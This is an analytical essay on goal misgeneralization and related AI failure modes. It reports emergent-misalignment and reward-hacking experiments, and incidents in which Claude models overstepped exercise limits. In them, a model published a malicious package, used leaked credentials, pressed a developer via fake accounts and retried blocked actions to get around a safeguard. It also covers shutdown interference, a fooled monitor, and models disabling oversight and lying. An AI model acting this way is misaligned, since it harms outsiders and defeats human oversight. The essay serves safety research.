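In experiments on "emergent misalignment", a model changed in a consistent direction but did not behave consistently. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions the team had selected, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, whereas the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less often. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

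If the rate had been the same for every question, four answers in five would have been acceptable and the error-incoherence would have been 0.8. The fine-tuned model had a new tendency, but it was far from the single-minded agent described in catastrophe scenarios. The experiment also doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback, because the training examples themselves were bad. It is closer to misspecification whose effects spread much further than expected.

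Anthropic has since found a similar spread in a model that takes actions. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It then gave the variant a security exercise that couldn't be completed honestly. The setting was a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison did so. Here too, training rewarded the wrong behavior, and the model extended that behavior to a situation where training had not rewarded it.

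### Break-ins during security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes the simulation. It mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

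In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided within its first 70 actions to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It published the package after about 1,400 actions. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a firm's live database.

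Over more than a thousand actions, the model kept to one plan and found another way whenever something blocked it. We would expect this if the model was pursuing a goal, but not if it was acting out of habit. The run is strong evidence that a current model can carry out a harmful plan coherently over a long period, at least when pursuing a task people have given it.

Results across runs are more mixed. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point at which it was about to commit to its plan, it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had separately tested the same model with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If we score each run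 as acceptable or not, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or 0.79, so most of the error counts as scatter. But it would make little difference to one real developer that most other runs went well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts how the model used fake accounts to press that developer to approve malicious code.

We can infer little about ordinary use from these runs, because the models had instructions to hack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. After the incidents were discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

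### Wrong goal, faulty reward, unclear instructions or poor judgment

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July 2026 and at first considered them closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated, and the company accepted these statements as sincere. Its later tests cast doubt on this. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

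Mythos 5's stated view of the situation also had little influence on what it did. When researchers added stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model noted that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal what they had done.

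The Mythos 5 incident resembles goal misgeneralization. People wanted the model to find the flag without harming outsiders, and it behaved as if only the flag mattered. These two goals lead to the same behaviour unless the model can reach an outsider. The model also kept its abilities, and it stopped when researchers told it plainly enough, so it was evidently capable of the intended behaviour.

We lack evidence that the model's training feedback was correct. Anthropic found flawed training tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable and the model guessed passwords or invented data instead. In about 0.025% of training episodes, it excused such conduct on the grounds that the environment was simulated. This behavior became less common during training, which counts against the simple explanation that rewards had taught it. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the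 difference between its models in related tests, but it did not find a definite root cause. Misspecification is therefore at least as plausible as goal misgeneralization, and both may have contributed.

Part of the failure also resembles a shortcut. Many training environments are simulations, so the model may have learned to assume it is in one when unsure. Anthropic raises this possibility but has not confirmed it. The assumption would be reliable in training but wrong on the real internet, much like an image classifier's assumption that an animal on snow is a wolf. It would have removed a reason for restraint, and the model's persistence would then have led to the break-in. Classifying the incident as only shortcut learning or only goal misgeneralization would leave out part of the explanation.

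The other incidents had different mixtures of causes. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. None of the instructions in these incidents stated which systems were in scope, so unclear instructions were part of the problem. But whenever researchers asked the model who had authorised the attack, it answered that nobody had. It could have reached that conclusion without being asked, so this was largely poor judgment.

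During an exercise, an internal research model's target machine was automatically shut down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, tested at length whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica. It then broke into an unrelated system. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but in replays from that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Evidence about whether its targets were real did change the model's behaviour, but the model weighed that evidence badly.

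Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify their reasoning, so the diagnoses are less certain than the record of what the models did. It has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to investigate the incidents independently.

### What happens when people try to stop a model

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some language models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed ambiguous instructions as the explanation. The models had been told both to finish their tasks and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the two researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared in their tests. Palisade later found that clearer instructions did not eliminate it in every model, so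 ambiguity may not be the whole explanation. Still, the original finding is weak evidence that models value their own survival, because a model trying only to finish its work might have done the same.

The 2026 incidents allow a more varied test because Anthropic replayed parts of them with changes that indicated, some more directly than others, that the models should stop.

| Model | Change | Result |
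|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the real internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route; looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the outside system that access was not permitted | Continued to engage with it in about 23% of replays, down from 69% |
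| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped in every replay |
| Internal research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was down |

Clear instructions usually worked. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command to quit was broken, and the model tried it seven more times before the run ended. An agent protecting its goal from interference would be unlikely to keep trying to quit.

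The fading effect of the reminder is more troubling. Mythos 5 obeyed the reminder when it was the latest thing the model had read, but often stopped after a few turns of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The effect doesn't require any wish to avoid correction, but a model that drifts back to its plan may be nearly as hard for an operator to manage as one that opposes correction, especially in a run that lasts a day or more.

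Mythos 5 came closest to real resistance when Anthropic tested a safeguard that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. The safeguard would have blocked 66% of the model's actions during the incident. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action in a slightly different way. It made no sophisticated attempt to defeat the safeguard, and Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack when blocked. Developers want agents to work around ordinary software errors, but Mythos 5 treated a prohibition like one of those errors. This could reflect either poor judgment or a goal that did not include respecting prohibitions.

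Oversight can also fail when a model isn't trying to evade it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Researchers found no sign that Mythos 5 had written its reasoning with the monitor in mind. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers told it that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. This gives some reason to doubt its candour but is far from showing that it planned to deceive.

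In simulated versions of the incidents, later models took severely harmful actions less often. Mythos 5 took at least one in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another set of tests, a model could complete the task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross that boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in one of its comparisons, so greater capability doesn't have to bring more reckless behaviour.

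XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models' apparent improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had already warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. A model may behave better when it knows its conduct is being judged, but it may behave worse when it thinks its surroundings aren't real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Simulated tests could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be on a real network.

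## Do the two kinds of failure need different remedies?

The most obvious repair is the same for wrong goals and shortcuts. Whether a classifier relies on snow or an agent runs past a coin, researchers can add training examples in which the misleading feature and the intended one appear separately. Developers don't need to tell the two failures apart to make this repair. They would have a practical reason to do so, even if the line between them is blurred, if the two called for different repairs.

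### More varied training data

For the wolf classifier, these would be photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow. For the CoinRun agent, they are levels with the coin somewhere other than the end. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and higher shares improved it further. Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of every level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, although in training it had never seen one in the first 80%.

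Only the right kind of variety helps. CoinRun's training levels already varied in layout, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles but nothing about the coin. Similarly, more photographs of wolves in snow wouldn't fix the wolf classifier. How much variety is enough is also hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese it had to reach was always in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed within larger and larger areas around that corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere but kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

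Researchers who work on shortcuts also use invariance methods to look for features whose connection to the right answer is the same in every group of training data. A metal token on an X-ray may be associated with pneumonia in one hospital but not in another, while the signs of disease in the lung should mean the same in both. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such methods might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. But trainers would still need some groups of levels with the coin in a different place, because otherwise both goals fit every group.

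### Searching for the revealing cases

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few training levels that reveal a wrong goal may not be enough to prevent it, and how training could produce more of them. Suppose an agent always goes to the corner of a maze, where the cheese usually is, and earns 1 if the cheese is there and 0 if it isn't. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training levels, the agent's average reward is 1 − α. When α is 1%, that average is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this agent. More generally, they prove that if α is no greater than ε, training that gets only within ε of the best average may produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal, which here is reaching the corner.

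Their remedy uses regret, the gap between what an agent earns on a level and the most that any agent could earn there:

regret = best possible reward − actual reward.

A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing the levels where regret is highest. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't, so the adversary will choose only levels of the second kind, and the agent's average reward will fall from 0.99 to 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent is trained to within ε of the lowest regret against a perfect adversary, it will earn within ε of the best possible reward on any later mixture of the same levels.

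They tested this in three maze games. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless revealing levels made up about 10% of all levels in two games and about 1% in the third. Training with an adversary usually needed fewer revealing levels. The most capable adversary, which knew the best possible reward for each level, worked at every proportion they tried, down to one revealing level in 100,000. But in a game with keys and chests, one adversary that had to estimate the best possible reward did worse than ordinary training.

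A trainer could also search for the pictures a classifier gets most wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function. Their method assumes that feedback is correct in the rare cases where the proxy and the true goal disagree. They note that researchers studying misleading correlations in classifiers make the same assumption.

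The two failures also share the main obstacle to a remedy, which is that somebody has to provide the cases that reveal them. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often leave out the relevant variety even for image classifiers. Conditions that nobody thinks of as variable, such as the absence of a pandemic, are even harder to vary.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Since no training set can cover everything, a system could instead detect that a situation is new and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the CoinRun agent, which could call on a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The paper compared seven ways of deciding when to call, using 1,000 random seeds. Five relied on the agent's outputs for its possible actions, such as how strongly it preferred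 one. The other two used Deep SVDD, which learns a boundary around familiar examples and treats anything outside it as new.

Asking for help consistently improved the results, but asking at random worked better than the five methods based on actions and about as well as the two that used Deep SVDD. Methods based on the agent's internal state tended to call the mentor only after the agent had made its mistake. Further investigation suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin. During training, the agent had never needed to know where the coin was, and if it doesn't register the coin, it can't notice that the coin has moved.

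Plaut, who worked on the experiment, describes a follow-up led by Pavel Czempin in which the mentor, once called, played the rest of the level. The baseline was to call the mentor with a fixed probability at the start of each level. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble (a group of networks whose disagreement signals uncertainty) beat that baseline. Two simple rules did best, one of which called the mentor when even the agent's most probable action had a low probability. Methods of this sort had done worse than asking at random in 2024, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

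The other rule called the mentor with a small probability q at every step, whatever the agent was doing. The chance that it has called by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t.

If q is 1%, this chance is about 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. The rule therefore mostly affects levels that take a long time, as they do when the agent has run past the coin. In effect, the agent asks for help when a task is taking too long. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun. If the agent did damage on arrival, the mentor would often come too late.

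Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to people when the models disagree. This may not work, because Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with different random seeds learned the same wrong goals. The agents in an ensemble might all run right, leaving no disagreement to trigger deferral.

Image classifiers have much the same blind spot. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) analyses a simplified classifier that relies partly on background features, and proves that a picture with nothing relevant in it can still get a confident label. If the classifier's two labels are equally common, the probability it gives to one of them is

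σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s measures how strongly the background points to that label. When s is 5, the probability is over 99%. A photograph of an empty snowfield could therefore get a confident "wolf", and a detector that looked for low confidence would miss it.

The time-based rule is no use for a classifier, which answers in a single step. But the rule isn't specific to wrong goals, because a stuck agent would trigger a call to the mentor just as readily.

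Language-model agents can learn when to ask a person for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded agents for asking about gaps in a task and penalised needless questions. Agents trained only on database tasks also became better at asking in software engineering, and vice versa. Better asking was associated with completing more tasks. But this training dealt with missing information, and an agent with a wrong goal might have a reason not to ask. To address this, Plaut proposes designing agents that are uncertain about their objective, so that asking helps them find out what it is.

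### When a model behaves well only while observed

More varied training may not expose the hypothetical deceptive model that Shah and colleagues describe, because it would behave well in the added situations too. An adversary that searches for situations with high regret won't find any unless it can stage one in which the model believes it is unobserved. Varied data might still help earlier, by correcting a wrong goal before the model is capable enough to hide it.

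Shah and colleagues expect the worst cases of goal misgeneralization to involve deception, but they think deception may also be detectable. A model can deceive people about its behaviour only if it in some sense knows that the behaviour isn't what they intended. Interpretability research, which studies models' internal computations, might find that knowledge. Trainers could then penalise deception and select models that produce good outputs for good reasons.

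Shah and colleagues also suggest having AI models help with the evaluation. In a method called debate, for example, two AI systems each earn a reward for credibly demonstrating flaws in the other's actions. An evaluator that shares the original model's weights or internal activations might also have access to the model's information about its own bad behavior, and could reveal it to people.

Neither approach is secure. Shah and colleagues warn that training might produce a model that deceives the interpretability tools as well. Friedl and colleagues find that many strategies for training honest reporting risk goal misgeneralization themselves, so a model might report honestly wherever trainers can check and differently elsewhere.

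These remedies can't help with the wolf classifier, because it has no information that snow is the wrong clue. They can't help with the CoinRun agent either, because it apparently doesn't even represent the coin. The remedies do differ, but the difference is between models that knowingly deceive people and all other models, which include most known examples of goal misgeneralization.

Interpretability can help with simpler failures too. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent controlled by a decision tree, a set of readable if-then rules. In training, the agent's target was always in the top right corner of a small grid, with lava in a fixed place. The agent solved the task, but its rules showed, without any specially designed test, that it hadn't learned to seek the target in general. Explanations also revealed the wolf classifier's failure to the students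 who inspected it. Large neural networks are much harder to read than a small tree, whichever kind of failure one is looking for.

### When better skills make things worse

A better practical argument for the distinction concerns which improvements are worth making. Mikulik's two axes implied that more robust skills could make a system more dangerous, and a short calculation shows when. Let c be the chance that a system's ability survives a change of situation, and g the chance that, if it does, the system still pursues the intended goal. Success is worth 1, a breakdown 0, and competent pursuit of the wrong goal −L. Then

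expected value = c × g − c × (1 − g) × L = c[g − (1 − g)L].

A higher g never hurts, but a higher c helps only if the part in square brackets is positive, which requires g to be greater than L/(1 + L). For L = 9, g must be greater than 0.9.

| Chance that the goal survives (g) | Harm of a wrong goal (L) | Expected value at c = 0.5 | Expected value at c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
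| 0.80 | 9 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| 0.95 | 99 | −2.00 | −3.60 |

In the second row, better skills raise the system's success rate from 40% to 72%, yet its expected value falls. A developer who measured only the success rate would think the system had improved.

The argument depends on a breakdown being harmless. If a breakdown costs B, the threshold becomes

(L − B)/(1 + L).

With L = 9 and B = 4, g only has to exceed 0.5. If a breakdown is at least as bad as a wrong goal, as it may be for a car at speed, better skills never do harm. They also did no harm in CoinRun, where L was 0.

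It also matters whether developers can change c without changing g, since varied training may raise both. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) argues that if badly wrong goals tend to come with lost abilities, developers are unlikely to deploy the systems that have them. Few systems in use would then combine strong skills with a badly wrong goal. But this offers little reassurance if a system starts pursuing a wrong goal, with its skills intact, only after deployment.

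### Classifiers that can decline to answer

A sceptic can object that the same trade-off applies to an ordinary classifier. Suppose a program that reads scans can refer difficult ones to a doctor. Let c now be the chance that it answers and g the chance that its answer is right. A right answer is worth 1, a referral 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected value is again c[g − (1 − g)L], so making the program answer more scans with the same accuracy lowers the expected value whenever g is below L/(1 + L).

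This result is much older than the term "goal misgeneralization". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. If a wrong label costs 1 and declining to answer costs r, a classifier with two labels should choose a label only if that label's probability is above 1 − r. With r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, the same as for L = 9.

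*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and no points for "I don't know". For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software. A model gets its highest expected score on such a benchmark by always guessing, even when a wrong answer would do far more harm in real use than no answer.

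The objection is right about the mathematics. The trade-off exists wherever acting wrongly is worse than not acting, whether or not the system has plans or goals. We also can't assume that a classifier will be uncertain when it is wrong, since one that relies on a shortcut may be most confident then. The calculation is a good reason to measure harmful errors separately from failures to act, for classifiers as much as for agents.

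Agents still differ from classifiers because an agent's L may rise as its skills grow and enable it to cause worse outcomes. If L rises from 9 to 99, the required g rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so a goal that was reliable enough for a weaker agent may not be for a stronger one. The harm from a skin-lesion classifier's mistakes depends on what doctors do with its answers, so it doesn't increase when the classifier gets better at detecting rulers.

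An agent also needs a safe way to decline. Plaut and his collaborators tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, some of them risky. When they added a prompt that told the models when to quit, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. They didn't compare this prompt with one that only told the models to be careful, so it is unclear how much the option to quit contributed. The remedy also relies on the model's cooperation. A classifier's developers can set its threshold for declining and have the program enforce it, but an agent with a reason to avoid correction might not quit when it should.

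## Does greater danger justify a separate term?

Even if capable systems with wrong goals are more dangerous than systems that fail to generalise in other ways, researchers could study them more closely without giving their failure a separate name. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, addressed this point in his answer to nostalgebraist's 2020 question. He thought danger alone was a poor basis for a concept, but danger combined with a certain mechanism was a better one.

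### Danger combined with search

Demski distinguished two kinds of optimization. Selection means picking from a range of options, for instance by searching through possible plans. Control means steering the world in a particular direction, with or without a search. For example, a thermostat controls a room's temperature without ever comparing alternatives.

Some trained models might reliably steer the world in a direction nobody intended. Only their impact distinguishes them from other generalisation failures, so Demski conceded that new terminology for them might seem odd when "impactful generalization failures" would do. But he thought this description gave researchers relatively little guidance. They would know which outcomes to fear, but not what to look for in a model or how training might produce it.

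Other models might search internally for ways to achieve a goal. These are easier to recognise as a distinct phenomenon, especially if their task didn't call for search. For example, engineers who had trained a network to recognise faces would be surprised to find it comparing plans. Why such a model would be dangerous is less obvious, since a model can search thoroughly for good chess moves without affecting anything beyond the board.

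In Demski's view, only models that do both are distinct as well as dangerous. He expected the two properties to go together because a model that searches already has the machinery for complex planning.

His argument depends on this expectation. Left-handed people with tuberculosis are a well-defined group with a serious disease, but doctors don't need a word for them because left-handedness has nothing to do with the disease. Similarly, Demski's combined class is useful only if search makes serious harm more probable. It plausibly does for harms that take many steps, but this is much less plausible for harms that take one wrong move. Demski had also argued that models could be dangerous without any internal search, so his combined class leaves out some dangerous models.

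The class is also much narrower than goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent affected nothing outside its game, and nobody has shown that it searches internally. Claude Mythos 5 comes closer, since it tried one route after another before publishing a malicious package on a real repository. But this behaviour is only indirect evidence of internal search, and researchers would have to examine the model's computations to be sure. Demski's argument therefore supports a concept much like the mesa-optimizer, but leaves open whether anyone needs a term that also covers the CoinRun agent.

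Nostalgebraist had asked for a real case in which people overlooked such systems, and Demski also suggested one, Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Demski had once found it plausible that this was the rational ideal. But some of those programs might simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could predict the data correctly for a while so that they could later mislead anyone relying on their predictions. This possibility might change the mind of someone who had argued that Solomonoff induction would hardly ever generalise badly.

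The example is remote from practice, because the method requires unlimited computing power. Still, people found a possible failure by thinking specifically about internal search, after more general reasoning had missed it. But Demski agreed with nostalgebraist that the case for a really robust alignment method probably wouldn't mention internal search, because the arguments that ruled out other failures would rule out this one too. So the concept could help researchers find problems even if the eventual solution didn't use it.

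### What a useful term has to do

Researchers can use a term if they can tell which cases it covers and those cases share a cause or respond to the same treatment. Knowing that a case falls under the term should also let them predict something they couldn't predict from a broader term.

The definitions of goal misgeneralization disagree about classifiers and leave many borderline cases, but that alone doesn't disqualify the term. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) argues that categories used for prediction and explanation must fit the causal structure of the world. Biologists can't define "gene" more or less as they please, the way people can define "fish fork". Sometimes a category fits the world better if its boundary is blurred. Boyd regards a biological species as a cluster of properties that usually occur together because of mechanisms such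 as interbreeding. When a new species evolves from an old one, some populations are in between, and a sharp line through them would hide how evolution works.

Some philosophers are stricter and require, among other criteria, that there be no smooth transition between one kind and the next, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). For example, chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, with nothing in between. Few categories of AI failure could meet that standard, but many biological species couldn't either.

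On Boyd's account, competent pursuit of a wrong goal would be a good scientific category if skill, persistence, concealment and resistance to correction tended to occur together, and if a goal that guides planning explained why. The evidence is partial. The CoinRun agent kept its skills but had no correction to resist. Mythos 5 was persistent, but it usually stopped when the instructions were clear enough, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory test in which more of these properties appeared together. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about what they had done. However, these models got their goal from their instructions. If there is a natural cluster, it seems to consist of capable systems that pursue a goal too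 single-mindedly, wherever the goal came from.

Psychologists have long worried about the "jangle fallacy", which Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, explains as assuming that two names refer to different things when they refer to much the same thing. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* attributes the idea to Kelley, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". A more recent example, from *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, is "grit" and "conscientiousness". The reverse mistake, the "jingle fallacy", is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name.

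Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a specific form of robustness failure", and giving a subtype its own name is not a fallacy, just as we can call some trees oaks. Its relation to shortcut learning is more awkward, because "go right" fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, and the literature describes the X-ray classifier as an example of both. Anyone who treated the two as unrelated failures because they have different names would be committing the jangle fallacy.

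The value of the narrower name depends on what people can predict with it. Brown and Young's results show that someone who knows an agent's proxy goal can often predict what it will do in a new maze, which isn't possible for someone who knows only that it has a robustness failure. But knowing that the agent relied on the shortcut "go right" would usually lead to the same forecast as knowing that it had the goal "go right". The forecasts would differ mainly when something blocked the agent's usual route.

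In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes testing whether a disagreement is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet, for example, may agree about its size and orbit and have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet". When a word has several meanings, Chalmers gives each one a subscript. Here, GM₁ can stand for goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, for reinforcement learning only, and GM₂ for the same term as Shah and colleagues define it. Both sides can then agree that the X-ray classifier isn't a case of GM₁. Whether it is a case of GM₂ depends on how quickly developers could tune it to detect pneumonia, which they can find out by experiment.

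Other disagreements remain under the ban, including whether ordinary training is likely to produce a model that plans towards a wrong goal, and whether skills and goals become more robust together. These disputes are about AI systems, so no choice of vocabulary will settle them.

Chalmers also advises people to ask what role they want a term to play instead of what a thing really is. An engineer repairing a training process and a regulator trying to prevent disasters may need different terms.

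### Tumours and software vulnerabilities

Other fields do have terms for the more dangerous members of a class. Doctors distinguish malignant tumours from benign ones, and patients care about the difference mainly because malignant tumours are more likely to kill them. But doctors define malignancy by whether a tumour's cells can invade the surrounding tissue and spread to other parts of the body, not by the risk of death. A benign brain tumour can kill by pressing on the tissue around it, and basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, is malignant but rarely kills anyone. The mechanism also matters for treatment, because removing a benign tumour is often enough, whereas doctors treating a malignant one may have to look for cells that have already spread.

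Software engineers call a flaw a "vulnerability" if an attacker can exploit it. Such a flaw may have the same cause as a harmless bug, such as a missing check on the length of an input. If only one input in a trillion triggers a flaw, a program that receives a million random inputs a day would run into it about once in 2,700 years, but an attacker who has found that input can use it immediately. Average failure rates are therefore a poor guide to security, and engineers handle vulnerabilities differently from other bugs, for example by keeping them secret until a fix is ready. They record severity separately, often with a score from 0 to 10, and some vulnerabilities score very low.

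This is probably the best precedent for a concept of competent wrong-goal pursuit, because the term is useful even though the flaws it covers can have the same causes as other flaws. A system that planned towards a wrong goal could take the attacker's place by searching for the rare cases in which safeguards fail. Mythos 5 did something like this on a small scale when it responded to a blocked action by trying a slightly different one. The X-ray classifier cannot do this, and the CoinRun agent had no safeguards to get past. The precedent therefore supports a term for systems that look for ways around safeguards, however they acquired their goals.

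### The same danger from other causes

Three equally capable agents might maintain the software of an electricity grid and all try to reduce reported outages at any cost. The first has this goal because its designers mistakenly rewarded it only for fewer reported outages. The second received correct feedback, but in all its training situations, fewer reported outages also meant a safer grid. The third would normally behave well, but a saboteur has instructed it to pursue this goal. All three would loosen the same safety thresholds and have the same reason to avoid interruption. Yet only the second is a case of goal misgeneralization. The first is a case of misspecification, and the third is a case of misuse.

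Langosco and colleagues are right that an agent can use its abilities to do great harm in pursuit of a wrong goal, but that is true wherever the goal came from, which is the main gap in the argument from stakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists technical failures, corner cutting and malicious use as possible routes to an irreversible loss of control, and discusses misspecification alongside goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some people might direct an AI system to undermine human control because they think less control would be better, or might remove its restrictions because they have become attached to it.

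The danger also depends on where people use a system. According to the same report, an agent with cloud computing access has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Two agents could therefore learn the same wrong goal in the same way and still differ greatly in the harm they could do.

The danger thus lies in an outcome, the competent pursuit of something people don't want, which has several causes and already has names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misaligned" for systems with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, and "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. "Loss of control" also covers the saboteur's agent if nobody can stop it. Greater danger is a better reason for having these terms than for having "goal misgeneralization".

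A defender of the narrower term can reply that the cause affects the danger by changing how soon people notice the problem. Designers who reward the wrong thing can sometimes discover the mistake by checking the reward or by watching what scores well, as with the program that paused Tetris. If the feedback was correct, they will find nothing wrong with it. This difference is real but not dependable, because faulty feedback can also be hard to detect. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The evaluators were poorly placed to notice that their own feedback was faulty.

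The cause matters more when developers repair the system. They would have to rewrite the reward for one grid agent, add training situations that expose the wrong goal for another, and restrict who can give instructions to a third. The term "goal misgeneralization" helps them diagnose the problem, and it would be just as useful for a harmless game agent.

Danger can still justify a term with a purely practical purpose. "Notifiable disease" works well because doctors use it to decide what to report, not how to treat a patient. A regulator might want a similar category for AI incidents. But "goal misgeneralization" would be a poor choice, because nobody could apply it before establishing that the training feedback had been correct. Anthropic, for example, could describe in detail what Mythos 5 had done to outside systems, but had not found a definite root cause even after extensive tests.

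### Attention gained and effort wasted

The clearest benefit of the term "goal misgeneralisation" is that it helps explain why a better-written objective might not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers, explains misspecification and goal misgeneralisation together in one short box that readers with no background in machine learning can follow. "Shortcut learning" would have conveyed the point less well, because it doesn't suggest a system that acts.

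The name may also have attracted research, such as the mentor experiments and Brown and Young's work with maze agents. But interest in AI safety grew quickly after 2022 anyway, and no one can say how many such experiments people would have run under an older name.

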